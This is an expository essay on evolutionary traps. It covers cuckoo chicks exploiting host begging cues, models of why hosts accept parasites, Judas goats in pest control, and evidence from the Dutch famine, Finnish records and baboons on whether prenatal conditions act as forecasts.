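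*Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how a cuckoo takes over a warbler nest. The female cuckoo removes one of the warblers' eggs, lays one of her own and leaves, all in under ten seconds. Her egg hatches before the others, and the chick, still naked and blind, pushes everything else out of the nest. The warblers feed it for about 20 days in the nest and two more weeks after it leaves, and none of their own young from that nest survive.

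### One chick that sounds like a brood

A reed warbler cannot see how much food its chicks need, so it relies on the open mouths (gapes) it sees and the begging calls it hears. In a nest without a cuckoo, more gapes and faster calling usually mean more hungry chicks, so bringing more food is the right response. Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation*, studied how these signals work and how the cuckoo exploits them.

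A cuckoo chick shows only one gape, yet reed warblers feed it about as often as a brood of four. Davies, Kilner and Noble reported experiments on how it does this in 1998. To test whether its size was enough, they replaced warbler broods with single blackbird or song thrush chicks as heavy as a cuckoo. They then played recorded begging calls from a loudspeaker beside these chicks.

| What the warblers had in the nest | Calls per second | How much they fed it |
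|---|---|---|
| One blackbird or thrush chick | About 1 | About as much as one warbler chick |
| The same, with recorded cuckoo calls | About 5.6 from the recording | As much as a cuckoo chick |
| The same, with recorded calls of a warbler brood | About 3.6 from the recording | As much as a cuckoo chick |
| One cuckoo chick | 5.6 | As much as a whole brood |

A single warbler chick calls only about 0.3 times per second. To test whether any extra noise would make the parents work harder, the researchers also played recordings at nests with ordinary warbler broods. The calls of a single warbler chick had no effect, but the calls of a cuckoo or a whole brood increased feeding.

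The cuckoo chick calls even faster than a brood, probably to make up for having only one gape. As a hypothetical example, if warblers judged the number of chicks by averaging what they see and what they hear, a cuckoo chick would have to sound like seven chicks to get as much food as four.

Young warblers have less reason than a cuckoo to call faster. A warbler chick would make all the extra effort itself but share the extra food with its siblings, while a cuckoo gets all of it. This may be why calling remains a fairly reliable cue in ordinary nests.

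The cuckoo chick's bright red gape does not seem to be the supernormal stimulus that biologists had often supposed. In *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, Nobel, Davies and colleagues (1999) reddened the gapes of robin, dunnock and reed warbler chicks and found that the parents gave them no more food than other chicks. Earlier work found that cuckoo calls increased feeding by red-winged blackbirds, but *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that they reduced feeding by male barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely use as hosts.

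A cuckoo chick might not gain by begging even harder, because its foster parents may be unable to sustain a higher feeding rate for weeks. At filmed nests in the Dutch dunes, meadow pipits fed cuckoo chicks less often per hour than their own broods. The cuckoos still received about as many feeds in total, because they stayed in the nest for 22 days compared with the pipit chicks' 13.

### Why learning to recognise chicks can backfire

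Reed warblers often reject eggs that look unlike their own, but they usually accept a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like a warbler. Davies describes Arnon Lotem's 1993 explanation, which is based on what a bird can safely learn from its first nest.

A young warbler learns what its eggs look like from its first clutch. If that clutch includes a cuckoo egg, the bird learns to accept both kinds, so in later years it will be vulnerable to similar cuckoo eggs but will still accept its own. Learning to recognize chicks from a first brood is more dangerous, because if the nest is parasitized, the cuckoo is the only chick left in it. A warbler that learned from that brood would treat the cuckoo as its own kind and reject its real chicks from then on, an error biologists call misimprinting.

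Suppose that 100 pairs breed in two seasons and that cuckoos parasitise 20% of undefended nests in each season. A pair raises four young if it has no cuckoo in its nest and none if it accepts one. A pair that recognises and rejects the cuckoo, as an egg or as a chick, saves enough time or eggs to raise two. Assume also that the only mistakes come from misimprinting.

| Rule | Young in first season | Second season: 80 pairs that had no cuckoo in the first | Second season: 20 pairs that had a cuckoo in the first | Total |
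|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every egg and chick | 320 | 256 | 64 | 640 |
| Learn eggs from the first clutch | 320 | 288 | 64 | 672 |
| Learn chicks from the first brood | 320 | 288 | 0 | 608 |

Hosts that learn to recognise their eggs raise more young than hosts that accept everything, but hosts that learn to recognise their chicks raise fewer. Of the 80 pairs that learned to recognise their own chicks, 16 get a cuckoo in the second season and raise two young each by rejecting it, a gain of 32 young. Of the 20 pairs that learned to recognise a cuckoo as their own, 16 hatch their own chicks in the second season and reject them, a loss of 64 young.

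These two groups are always the same size. If *q* is the probability of getting a cuckoo, *x* the number of young in a normal brood and *b* the number a pair can raise after rejecting a cuckoo chick, learning chicks changes the average number of young per pair by

*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *x*).

Learning to recognize chicks is therefore better only if *b* is larger than *x*, which is unlikely because a pair that rejects a cuckoo has already lost its first brood and part of the season. How common cuckoos are changes the size of the loss but does not turn it into a gain. A longer life does not help either, because every later season adds gains and losses in the same proportion.

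This calculation ignores the effort of raising chicks. Lyu and Liang (2021), in *Parasitism is always costly to the host*, add it to a two-season model based on Lotem's and find that learning can sometimes evolve. Suppose that raising either a cuckoo or a normal brood takes effort worth 1.5 young, and that the figure of two young from a replacement nest already has the effort of raising them subtracted. Counting the effort saved, rejecting a cuckoo gains 3.5 young and wrongly rejecting a normal brood loses only 2.5, so learning to recognize chicks becomes the better rule. Lotem's conclusion therefore holds only if the effort of raising chicks is small enough compared with the value of a brood.

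### Hosts that reject cuckoo chicks

Some hosts reject cuckoo chicks. Langmore and colleagues reported in 2003 that superb fairy-wrens in Australia do so at 40% of nests with a cuckoo, according to the University of Cambridge. The female leaves the chick to starve and starts a new nest.

Fairy-wrens seem to avoid the worst of the misimprinting problem by using a cue they do not have to learn from their first brood. They usually raise three or four chicks, so a chick alone in the nest is probably a cuckoo. A female is also more likely to reject a chick whose begging call sounds wrong. She does learn from experience with her own young, which makes her better at recognising cuckoos. But a female whose first chick was a cuckoo could still notice in later years that her own broods contain several chicks. Rejecting lone chicks would put a fairy-wren's own single chick at risk, but this is a small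 problem if such broods are rare.

Fan-tailed gerygones, small songbirds that host another bronze-cuckoo in New Caledonia, usually throw the cuckoo chick out of the nest within 24 hours of hatching. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* reports that chicks do not develop recognisable begging calls until they are three or four days old, so the parents probably rely on sight. The cuckoo chick's down is sparser and more bristly than that of their own chicks.

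American coots lay eggs in one another's nests, and according to *How to learn to recognize conspecific brood parasitic offspring* (2020), parents learn which chicks are theirs from the order in which the eggs hatch. A reed warbler that learned from the first chick to hatch would mistake the cuckoo for its own, since the cuckoo hatches first.

These cases limit Lotem's argument but do not refute it. *Ejecting chick cheats* notes that the model assumes learned recognition and does not apply to birds that recognise a foreign chick without learning. The assumption also fails for many hosts, because birds breeding for the first time often reject parasites. Even reed warblers desert some cuckoo chicks, about 15% in one population that Grim and colleagues described in 2003. They may do this without recognising the chick as foreign, for example if they stop feeding any brood that makes unusual demands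 for too long.

### Slow evolution or costly mistakes?

Biologists have two general explanations for why hosts accept parasites. Under evolutionary lag, hosts would do better to reject them, but the defence has not yet evolved or spread. Under evolutionary equilibrium, acceptance is stable because hosts would lose more through mistakes than they would save by rejecting parasites.

Cuckoo eggs in reed warbler nests resemble the warblers' own, and a warbler that tries to reject the cuckoo's egg removes the wrong one 30% of the time. When it picks correctly, it breaks half an egg of its own on average. Davies gives the resulting payoffs, counted in the warblers' own eggs.

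| Response | No cuckoo egg | Cuckoo egg |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 4 | 0 |
| Reject | 3.6 | 1.75 |

If *q* is the proportion of nests with a cuckoo egg, rejecting is better when 1.75*q* is larger than 0.4(1 − *q*), or when *q* exceeds about 19%. Like the cut-offs in signal detection theory, this threshold depends on how common the danger is and on the loss from each mistake. Across Britain, cuckoos lay in about 6% of reed warbler nests, so accepting is normally better.

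The warblers' behaviour fits this calculation fairly well. They rejected 3% of model eggs that resembled their own, but 56% when researchers put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. Real cuckoos sometimes inspect nests without laying, so the warblers should not reject an egg every time they see one. At Wicken Fen in eastern England, the proportion of nests with cuckoo eggs fell from 22% in 1985 to between 2% and 6% in 1995–1997. Over the same period, the proportion of nests at which warblers rejected eggs unlike their own fell from 75% to 25%. Davies considers this too fast for genetic change, so the birds were probably adjusting their defence to the risk.

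Rejection can be costly in other ways:

- Misimprinting can affect eggs too. Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1992), in *Rejection of cuckoo eggs in relation to host age*, proposed that differences between young and older hosts could keep rejection at an intermediate level. Young birds accept more odd eggs, perhaps because they are still learning their own.
- Birds with small bills may be unable to remove a thick-shelled egg, leaving them to choose between accepting it and deserting the whole nest.
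- Cape bulbuls accept Jacobin cuckoo eggs that look nothing like their own. Lyu and Liang cite evidence that the bulbuls still have a fair chance of raising some young, while deserting would expose them to more predators and parasites later in the season.
- Great spotted cuckoos may punish magpies that reject their eggs by destroying the magpies' broods. Davies cites experimental evidence for this, but it could hardly work for common cuckoos, whose hosts have nothing left to lose.

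The best evidence for evolutionary lag comes from brown-headed cowbirds, North American brood parasites that have spread over the past two hundred years as people cleared forests. Hosoi and Rothstein compared grassland and scrub species, which have long lived alongside cowbirds, with forest species that met them recently. The old hosts rejected eggs more strongly. Among the old hosts, species that lost more young to cowbirds also rejected more, but the new hosts showed no such relationship. Grassland and forest birds differ in many ways that could explain the overall difference in rejection, but the relationship with losses is harder to explain without lag, because it suggests that only the old hosts have had time to evolve defences suited to their losses.

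Other evidence fits both lag and equilibrium. Davies classes a host as an acceptor if it rejects fewer than a quarter of eggs unlike its own. By this measure, 27 of 51 cowbird hosts are acceptors, compared with 15 of 58 cuckoo hosts. Lag could explain the difference, since more of the cowbird's hosts have only recently become hosts. But a model by Takasu produces a similar pattern at equilibrium. When some hosts evolve rejection, a parasite that uses many species becomes less common, and the remaining hosts may then do better to accept its eggs. Davies concludes that both lag and equilibrium probably occur in nature.

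Hosts that lag behind are in a trap as defined here if they would raise more young by rejecting the parasite. Acceptance had served them well until the parasite arrived. Hosts at equilibrium are not in a trap, even though some lose a whole brood, because no available rule would do better on average. Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing (2017), in *Trojan Females and Judas Goats*, use a narrower definition that excludes mimicry. They call mimicry deception and reserve "evolutionary trap" for unintended harm, except when people deliberately use a trap as a tool.

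### Why an imitator is harder to escape

If mayflies evolved to avoid strongly polarized light, they would be safer from asphalt, which would not change in response. But when hosts become better at recognising foreign eggs, cuckoos evolve too. Those whose eggs match the hosts' more closely leave more young, so mimicry improves. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* concludes that learning by hosts drives this process and also favours hosts that tolerate only smaller differences between eggs.

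Each female European cuckoo tends to use one host species, and cuckoos that use hosts with strong egg rejection lay eggs that closely match the hosts' own. Dunnocks reject no eggs, and the cuckoos that use them lay pale brown, spotted eggs among the dunnocks' plain blue ones. The cuckoo's laying habits are also suited to getting past its hosts' defences. Reed warblers are more likely to reject a model egg if it appears at dawn, before they have started laying, or after they have seen a cuckoo. A cuckoo lays in the afternoon, during the hosts' laying period, and leaves within seconds.

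Some young cuckoos can also adjust their calls to match a new host. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes young Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos, which at first beg like the chicks of their usual host, the superb fairy-wren. When researchers moved them to the nests of buff-rumped thornbills, their calls gradually came to resemble those of thornbill chicks. However, *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* reports that young cuckoos matched the calls of their main host but not those of a secondary one. They may have been unable to, or the secondary host may feed any chick regardless of its calls, so that imitation would bring no benefit.

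An imitator also depends on its victims. If hosts reject most cuckoo eggs or become scarce, a cuckoo that specialises in them declines, which gives the hosts some relief. Asphalt, by contrast, stays as attractive and deadly to mayflies however few are left. A cowbird falls between the two, because it can use other hosts while one of them disappears.

Imitation can even benefit the animal that responds to it. Biologists call courtship a "sensory trap" when one sex exploits a response that the other evolved for a different purpose. Some male fiddler crabs build small hoods of sand beside their burrows, and females approach the hoods as they would any object that offers safety from predators. A female that mates there may lose nothing, and the hood helps her find a male. Robertson and colleagues add that her sons can inherit the attractive trait, so the response need not be harmful. In some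 Mexican goodeid fish, males have a yellow band on the tail that resembles an insect larva. Where the band is most conspicuous, females have become less likely to bite at it but are still attracted to it in a mate, so a misleading cue can stop being harmful and still work in courtship.

### Traps that people set for pests

People who want to control a pest or who write misleading text for AI models can also change a misleading cue when their targets stop responding to it. Robertson and colleagues propose using evolutionary traps to control pests. Managers can set these traps in the same ways that traps arise by accident. For example, some farmers surround their crops with plants that smell attractive to stem-boring moths but cannot support their larvae. Adding a repellent to the crop would strengthen the effect by making the better place to lay eggs seem worse.

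Much of their advice is about stopping pests from learning or evolving to avoid the trap. They recommend combining several cues, so that an animal that learns to ignore one may still respond to another. They also suggest alternating cues between places or times, so that selection does not keep favouring the same change, and targeting behaviour that varies little genetically and is closely tied to survival or reproduction. Setting traps across more of the pest's range leaves fewer survivors to adapt. In some simulations, populations were likely to die out even when only 30% of the habitat was a trap.

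Their main example is the removal of more than 230,000 feral goats from three Galápagos islands. Hunting on the ground and from the air killed about 99% of them, but the last goats were hard to find, and earlier campaigns had failed at this stage. The managers released female goats with radio collars, which joined the remaining herds and led hunters to them. They later sterilised some of these "Judas goats" and gave them hormones that kept them attractive to males, so that wary males came to them. The Judas goats accounted for a tiny share of the goats killed, but they made it possible to complete the removal. Males kept responding to the scent of a fertile mate, normally a reliable cue, and hunters killed the animals they found before the herds could learn to avoid that cue.

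Robertson and colleagues also compared the harm done by accidental traps to find out which kind would work best against pests. Of 594 papers, 44 clearly showed a trap, and 27 had data they could combine. On average, the animals' survival or reproduction was about 1.3 standard deviations worse in the trap than outside it. Traps that worked only by making a poor option more attractive did significantly more harm than traps in which a good option had become worse. Robertson and colleagues also conclude that severe traps do more harm than equal-preference traps, but the evidence for this is weaker because the confidence intervals overlap. The average probably overstates the harm of a typical trap, since small effects are harder to detect and the analysis included only clear cases.

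## The Dutch famine and predictions made before birth

Reed warblers at Wicken Fen relaxed their defences within about ten years as cuckoos became scarce. A response that begins before birth is harder to reverse, because it can affect how fast a body grows or how many cells an organ has. If the conditions it suits never arrive, the animal may be affected for life. Some researchers think this happened to people whose mothers starved while pregnant during the Second World War and who then grew up with plenty to eat.

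### Voles that grow for the coming season

A day with 14 hours of light can fall in spring, when a young vole should grow fast and breed, or in late summer, when it should wait. To tell the seasons apart, a pup needs some record of whether earlier days were shorter or longer. *Maternal Photoperiodic Programming* describes experiments showing that montane voles have such a record. Researchers kept some pregnant females under 8 hours of light a day and others under 16, then moved the young to 14 hours at weaning. Pups from the short days grew and matured quickly, while pups from the long days delayed both.

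Milton Stetson, Teresa Horton and colleagues tested when the pups acquire this record. At birth they gave some pups to foster mothers that had lived under a different day length, and found that conditions in the womb determined how the pups later grew. *Ambient Temperature Effects on the Spring and Autumn Somatic Growth Trajectory*, a study of tundra voles, calls the two kinds of young "spring-programmed" and "autumn-programmed".

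The voles' response is uncontroversial, partly because the forecast is easy. It only has to hold for a season, and day length follows the calendar exactly. Food supplies decades ahead are much harder to predict.

### The thrifty phenotype

In 1989 the British epidemiologist David Barker and colleagues reported that heart disease was most common among people who had been small and thin at birth. Kuzawa (2018) recalls in *Which environments matter in studies of early life developmental plasticity?* how odd this seemed, because doctors regarded heart disease as a disease of excess.

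Hales and Barker proposed the thrifty phenotype hypothesis as an explanation in 1992. According to *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Stronger?*, they suggested that a poorly nourished fetus devotes less to producing cells important for normal metabolism. This saves resources when they are scarce, but if food is plentiful later, the person copes badly and is more prone to type 2 diabetes. The name refers to Neel's older idea of a thrifty genotype, in which genes rather than early experience make the metabolism unusually efficient.

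Gluckman, Hanson and Spencer went further in *Predictive adaptive responses and human evolution* (2005), defining a predictive adaptive response as a developmental change that mainly improves fitness later on and need not bring any immediate advantage. In the human case, a poorly fed fetus would develop a body suited to scarcity and suffer if food turned out to be plentiful. This would be a trap much like the young penguins', because a cue that used to predict food would have stopped doing so when modern food supplies improved.

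Hayward and Lummaa (2013), in *Testing the evolutionary basis of the predictive adaptive response hypothesis*, point out that the two hypotheses place the benefit at different ages. In Hales and Barker's version, the response helps the fetus or newborn survive, and disease decades later is a side effect. In the predictive version, the benefit comes in adulthood, and only if adult conditions are as poor as the early ones.

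### The Hunger Winter

The Dutch famine came close to an experiment on pregnant women because the population was adequately fed before and after it. In September 1944 the German occupiers banned food transport to the western Netherlands in response to a railway strike, and when they partly lifted the ban, the canals froze. Official rations fell below 1,000 calories a day in November and stayed between 400 and 800 for most of the next six months. By June 1945, a month after liberation, they were above 2,000.

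*Cohort profile* (Bleker, de Rooij and colleagues, 2021) describes 2,414 people born at term around this time in one Amsterdam hospital, the Wilhelmina Gasthuis. The researchers count a person as exposed if the mother's average ration was below 1,000 calories over any 13 weeks of pregnancy. They divide the exposed people into three 16-week groups by date of birth, and use people born before the famine or conceived after it as controls. Of the cohort, 741 people came to a clinic for measurements at about age 50.

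| | Born before famine | Exposed late in pregnancy | Exposed in mid-pregnancy | Exposed early in pregnancy | Conceived after famine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | Nov 1943–Jan 1945 | Jan–Apr 1945 | Apr–Aug 1945 | Aug–Dec 1945 | Dec 1945–Feb 1947 |
| People in cohort | 764 | 307 | 297 | 217 | 829 |
| Birth weight | 3,373 g | 3,133 g | 3,217 g | 3,470 g | 3,413 g |
| Blood glucose two hours after a sugar drink, age 50 | 5.7 mmol/l | 6.3 mmol/l | 6.1 mmol/l | 6.1 mmol/l | 5.9 mmol/l |
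| Coronary heart disease, age 50 | 3.8% | 2.5% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 2.6% |
| Deaths between 18 and 50 | 5.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% | 5.0% | 3.6% |

The glucose result is the most convincing. The difference is small, but it appeared in all three exposed groups and again at age 58, when each exposed group averaged 6.2 mmol/l and the two control groups averaged 5.8 and 5.9. The heart disease difference is larger, with about three times the usual rate after early exposure, but it is based on few cases. The researchers have also compared dozens of outcomes across several groups, so a few isolated differences could be due to chance.

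Most of the harm appeared in people exposed early in pregnancy, who were slightly heavier at birth than the controls. Barker's finding had made low birth weight look like the sign of poor conditions before birth, but the famine could also affect babies born at a normal weight. Bleker and colleagues explain the pattern by the timing of organ growth. Organs form early in pregnancy, and the kidneys and airways grow quickly in the middle months, when exposure went with more kidney and breathing problems. The explanation fits the airways less well, because obstructive airways disease was almost as common in people exposed early (23.0%) as in those exposed in mid-pregnancy (24.8%). The rates in the two control groups were 15.5% and 17.3%.

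Permanent effects on organ structure would help explain why a plentiful childhood did not undo the harm. Some animals can reverse an early response. Walasek and colleagues cite a freshwater snail that thickens its shell against predators and can completely reverse the change only if the predators disappear early in its development. In their model, the ability to undo early choices often evolves even if conditions never change within a lifetime, as long as young organisms are unsure what those conditions are. But the model assumes that the only disadvantage of undoing a change is the time it takes, which is unlikely to be true of a kidney or a pancreas.

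De Rooij, Painter and colleagues gave part of the cohort a more detailed test to find out how famine affects glucose. *Impaired Insulin Secretion After Prenatal Exposure to the Dutch Famine* reports that those exposed to famine secreted less insulin. This fits Hales and Barker's idea of a fetus that economises on metabolic cells, but it fits equally well with a pancreas that never developed properly for lack of food, so the finding cannot show that the change was ever useful.

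### Was it the hunger?

Besides going hungry, pregnant women during the famine were under stress, more exposed to infection, and sometimes eating unusual food such as tulip bulbs. Bleker and colleagues cannot separate the effects of these conditions from those of hunger. The women who conceived during the famine were also an unusual group, because the number of conceptions fell by about half. In the early-exposed group, 26% of mothers had never married, compared with 13% and 16% in the control groups.

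A second project, the Dutch Hunger Winter Families Study, controlled for some of these differences by comparing exposed people with their unexposed same-sex siblings. Bleker and colleagues report very similar results, so the effects are less likely to come from the kind of family that had children during the famine.

Military records offer a much larger sample, though only of men. Lumey, Ekamper and colleagues (2021), in *Overweight and obesity at age 19 after pre-natal famine exposure*, used the heights and weights of 371,100 conscripts born from 1944 to 1947. They compared the change across birth months in the famine cities with the change over the same months outside the western Netherlands. This removes the effect of nationwide changes, such as rising prosperity.

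Among sons of manual workers in those cities, exposure that began in the first three months of pregnancy multiplied the odds of being overweight by 1.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.06 to 1.60. Since 6.3% of all conscripts were overweight, that increase would bring the figure to about 8%. Among sons of non-manual workers the odds ratio was 0.95, and for both classes together it was 1.13, not statistically significant. A 1976 study reported more obesity in both classes, but it used an older measure based on weight for height. When Lumey and colleagues applied that measure, they too found an increase among sons of non-manual workers.

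The agreement that early pregnancy is the dangerous time is also weaker than it sounds, because the mothers in the two "early" groups went hungry for different parts of pregnancy. Lumey and colleagues' early group was born from May to July 1945, and most of the Amsterdam cohort's researchers would place those births in the mid-pregnancy window. Those conscripts' mothers went hungry from early pregnancy until nearly the end. Amsterdam's early group was conceived during the famine and born from late August onwards, so their mothers had enough food again in the later months.

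None of this yet shows a loss of fitness. In the Amsterdam cohort, people exposed before birth were no more likely than the controls to die between 18 and 50, when most people have their children. Higher mortality appeared later, and only in women. By about age 63, women exposed early in gestation had died at 1.9 times the rate of unexposed women. Diabetes or heart disease in late middle age seriously harms a person but may hardly change how many surviving children they leave.

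### Why Leningrad looked different

German forces besieged Leningrad from 1941 to 1944, and the hunger there lasted much longer than in Amsterdam. According to *The mothers have eaten unripe grapes*, birth weights fell by 500 to 600 grams, more than twice the fall after exposure late in pregnancy in the Dutch cohort. If hunger before birth simply does damage, diabetes should have been at least as common among people exposed before birth in Leningrad as among those exposed in the Dutch cohort.

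*Early-Life Nutritional Programming of Type 2 Diabetes* reports that in the one study usually cited, of 549 people, exposure to the siege of Leningrad before birth had no effect on glucose intolerance. It links this result to the hunger that continued after birth, which meant that children were born into conditions like those their mothers' diet had indicated. A systematic review, *Maternal nutrition and its intergenerational links to non-communicable disease metabolic risk factors*, also lists no significant differences in blood pressure, blood fats or glucose metabolism in the Leningrad study. Of the eleven famine studies it covers, seven found harm in at least one of these measures.

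Supporters of the predictive hypothesis often cite this contrast, but it compares only two cities. A sample of 549 could easily miss a difference as small as the Dutch one. Many people died in the siege, and those who survived it as infants may have been unusually robust. The survivors also did not stay hungry into middle age, so if a poor start followed by adequate food in adulthood were enough to cause diabetes, they should have developed it too. At most, the contrast suggests that food in early childhood matters. Rapid growth after undernutrition in the womb might be harmful in itself, even without a failed prediction.

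### A good start or a good match

The rival explanation is that early hardship leaves people worse off whatever conditions they meet later. Biologists call this a developmental constraint, or the silver-spoon hypothesis when they stress that a good start is an advantage everywhere. In *Testing early life effects frameworks*, Rosenbaum, Malani and colleagues (2025) define developmental constraints to include trade-offs that help a young animal survive in the short term but harm it later. Under this broad definition, the thrifty phenotype in its original form is itself a developmental constraint.

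To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare people who had good and bad starts, in both good and bad later conditions. The following numbers of surviving children are invented.

| Early conditions | Later conditions | If early hardship only does damage | If early hardship prepares for later hardship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 5 | 5 |
| Poor | Good | 4 | 4 |
| Good | Poor | 2 | 2 |
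| Poor | Poor | 1 | 3 |

Only the last row differs. The Dutch cohorts grew up after the war with enough food, so they provide data for only the first two rows. No study of them, however large or well designed, can show whether a poor start would have been useful in a poor adulthood.

The test requires what statisticians call a crossing interaction, in which the better start depends on the later conditions. Let *E* be 1 after poor early conditions and 0 otherwise, and *L* the same for later conditions. Then

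fitness = *w* − *aE* − *bL* + *dEL*.

Here *w* is fitness when both periods are good, *a* and *b* are the losses from early and later hardship, and *d* is the interaction. Under good later conditions, a poor start reduces fitness by *a*. Under poor later conditions, it changes fitness by *d* − *a*, so it is an advantage only if *d* is larger than *a*. In the table, *a* is 1, and *d* is 0 in the damage column and 2 in the other. If *d* were 0.5, the interaction would be positive and might be statistically significant, but people with a good start would still do better under both later conditions.

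A crossing pattern can also arise when early experience hasn't prepared animals for later conditions. Rosenbaum and colleagues give the example of roe deer, in which a harsh first year kills the weaker fawns and leaves survivors of higher quality on average. When conditions turn harsh again, these survivors outperform animals born in good years, so it looks as though their early experience had prepared them.

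### What happens when researchers make the comparison

Experiments that fill all four cells are practical in short-lived species. *Developmental plasticity* reports that researchers have done dozens on insects, amphibians, reptiles and plants, and that the results support constraints more strongly than prediction. A 2013 meta-analysis of such experiments by Uller, Nakagawa and English found only weak evidence that offspring do better when their environment matches their parents'. There are a few clear exceptions. In red squirrels and zebra finches, sounds that signal the quality of the environment early in life can produce changes that help later.

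To study people, Hayward and Lummaa used church records from four Finnish farming parishes between 1751 and 1877, before modern medicine and birth control. Conditions varied widely from year to year, and 42% of children died before the age of 15. The records therefore include many people who had poor conditions both early in life and as adults, as well as people with the other combinations. The researchers measured each year's conditions by how many infants died in the parish and by spring temperature, which affected the rye harvest. For early conditions, they averaged three years around birth. They followed the survival of 4,251 children and 2,036 adults, year by year, and the births of 629 married women.

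They found no benefit from a match between early and current conditions. Children born in colder years were more likely to die, and cold springs in later childhood harmed them more than they harmed children born in warmer years, the opposite of what the predictive hypothesis implies. The evidence for that interaction was slight, since adding it barely improved the statistical model. In one parish with records of crop yields, child mortality was highest when harvests had been poor both around birth and in the current year. Among adults, the data did not support any interaction between early and current conditions.

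The test was weaker for reproduction than for survival. Neither early nor current conditions affected whether a woman had a child in a given year, so a matching effect had little chance of appearing. The three-year averages also combined pregnancy with infancy, and the study could not examine survival before birth or in the first year. Hayward and Lummaa think prediction over such short periods remains plausible and suggest testing it.

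They also describe two smaller human studies with mixed results. In historical Quebec, the best season to be born depended on the quality of the habitat, and people lost the advantage if they moved between good and poor habitats. This supports matching, but the study covered only survival after 60, when selection is weak. Among Polish women, levels of a hormone linked to the chance of conceiving were lower in those who did a lot of physical work. Women who had been thin at birth had lower levels even at moderate activity, although the predictive hypothesis implies that they should cope better with hard conditions.

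A test published in 2026 is more favourable to the prediction hypothesis. *Prenatal and postnatal droughts interact in shaping cognitive development* reports that drought in early childhood did less harm to children's cognitive function if they had also experienced drought before birth. The later drought fell in the second or third year of life, so a prediction made before birth would have to hold for only a few years. The interaction was positive, as the hypothesis requires, but to show a benefit, the children who experienced both droughts would have to do better than those who experienced only the later one. Selection could also produce this result if drought before birth killed the frailest. Cognitive scores are also only an indirect measure of fitness.

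### The baboons of Amboseli

Baboons live long enough to resemble people in this respect, and rainfall at Amboseli in Kenya can vary fourfold between years. In 2015, Lea and colleagues reported on 50 female baboons there that had lived through both a drought and a normal year as adults. Those born in a drought were less likely to conceive when drought returned in adulthood. A bad start had made them worse at coping with bad conditions, which seemed to support developmental constraints.

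Rosenbaum and colleagues, who include Lea, have since analysed up to 295 females from the same population, with records from 1974 to 2023. They asked whether each female conceived, gave birth to a live infant and raised it to 70 weeks, about the age of weaning. Rainfall in a female's first year predicted none of these, and neither did the difference between that rainfall and the rainfall she experienced as an adult. For the second test, the researchers could compare the same female in different years, so lasting differences between animals can't explain the result.

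They also changed the statistical method. Their simulations had shown that an ordinary interaction test can confuse damage with mismatch, since early conditions enter into both. They therefore model an adult outcome *y* from early conditions *e* and the size of the later change, |Δ|:

*y* = β₀ + β₁*e* + β₂|Δ| + β₃*e*² + β₄|Δ|² + β₅*e*|Δ|.

The squared terms allow the effects to level off or get steeper. Developmental constraint means that *y* rises with *e* at a fixed |Δ|, and an adaptive response means that *y* falls as |Δ| grows at a fixed *e*. This approach does not fully solve the problem, because a change in rainfall also changes adult rainfall, and Rosenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that no regression can separate the two when early rainfall is held constant.

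Social rank gave slightly stronger results. Females born to low-ranking mothers lost more of their own infants, and there was a hint that a large change of rank between birth and adulthood also led to more losses. Both effects were uncertain once the researchers allowed for the number of tests. Baboons usually inherit their mother's rank, so the first effect might come from low rank in adulthood. The second effect also has other possible explanations, such as illness, which may cause a female to fall in rank.

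Early hardship may do its damage through lifespan rather than fertility. Earlier work at Amboseli found that females with several kinds of early hardship live much shorter lives, and that lifespan explains 80% to 90% of the variation in how many young a female leaves. Together with the Finnish records, these findings make the silver-spoon explanation the better supported one for long-lived primates, although the evidence from rainfall and fertility no longer supports it.

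### How far ahead a forecast can reach

A simple calculation suggests why prediction might fail in people even if it works in voles. Suppose each year is either good or bad, both are equally common, and the state changes from one year to the next with probability *s*. The correlation between neighbouring years, called the autocorrelation, is then ρ = 1 − 2*s*.

Let *x*ₖ be the probability that conditions *k* years from now are the same as today. They will also be the same a year later if they are the same in year *k* and do not change, or different in year *k* and change back:

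*x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ(1 − *s*) + (1 − *x*ₖ)*s*.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives *x*ₖ₊₁ − ½ = ρ(*x*ₖ − ½). The advantage over a coin toss therefore shrinks by a factor of ρ every year. Since *x*₀ is 1,

*x*ₖ = (1 + ρᵏ)/2.

| Autocorrelation (ρ) | Same state after 1 year | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 52% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 80% | 56% |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 98% | 91% |

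At ρ = 0.9, this year's food predicts food in a fetus's first year very well, but hardly predicts food in its twentieth. With the payoffs and cost used earlier for the cue-reliability threshold, and both states equally common, a cue has to be right 56.25% of the time to be worth following. The twenty-year forecast is right 56.1% of the time, which makes it slightly too unreliable to follow.

The women in the Finnish records had their first child at 26 on average and their last at 36. The forecast would be right 53% of the time at age 26 and 51% at age 36. For it to be right 90% of the time at 26, ρ would have to be about 0.991, so good and bad periods would have to last more than 200 years on average. These figures also assume that the mother's diet perfectly indicates the current state. If her diet indicates it correctly only 80% of the time, the accuracy of the twenty-year forecast falls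 to 54%.

Nettle, Frankenhuis and Rickard (2013), in *The evolution of predictive adaptive responses in human life history*, reached a similar conclusion with a more realistic model, built to explain why people with a hard childhood tend to have children earlier. Conditions in the model vary continuously. Each year's value is *r* times the previous year's plus a random part, scaled to keep the overall variation constant, as described in the supplement. Conditions *k* years apart therefore have a correlation of *r*ᵏ. At *r* = 0.9, conditions in the year of birth explain about 1.5% of the variation in conditions twenty years later. In the model, earlier reproduction could evolve as a forecast of the outside world only if early cues were highly valid and the autocorrelation was almost perfect.

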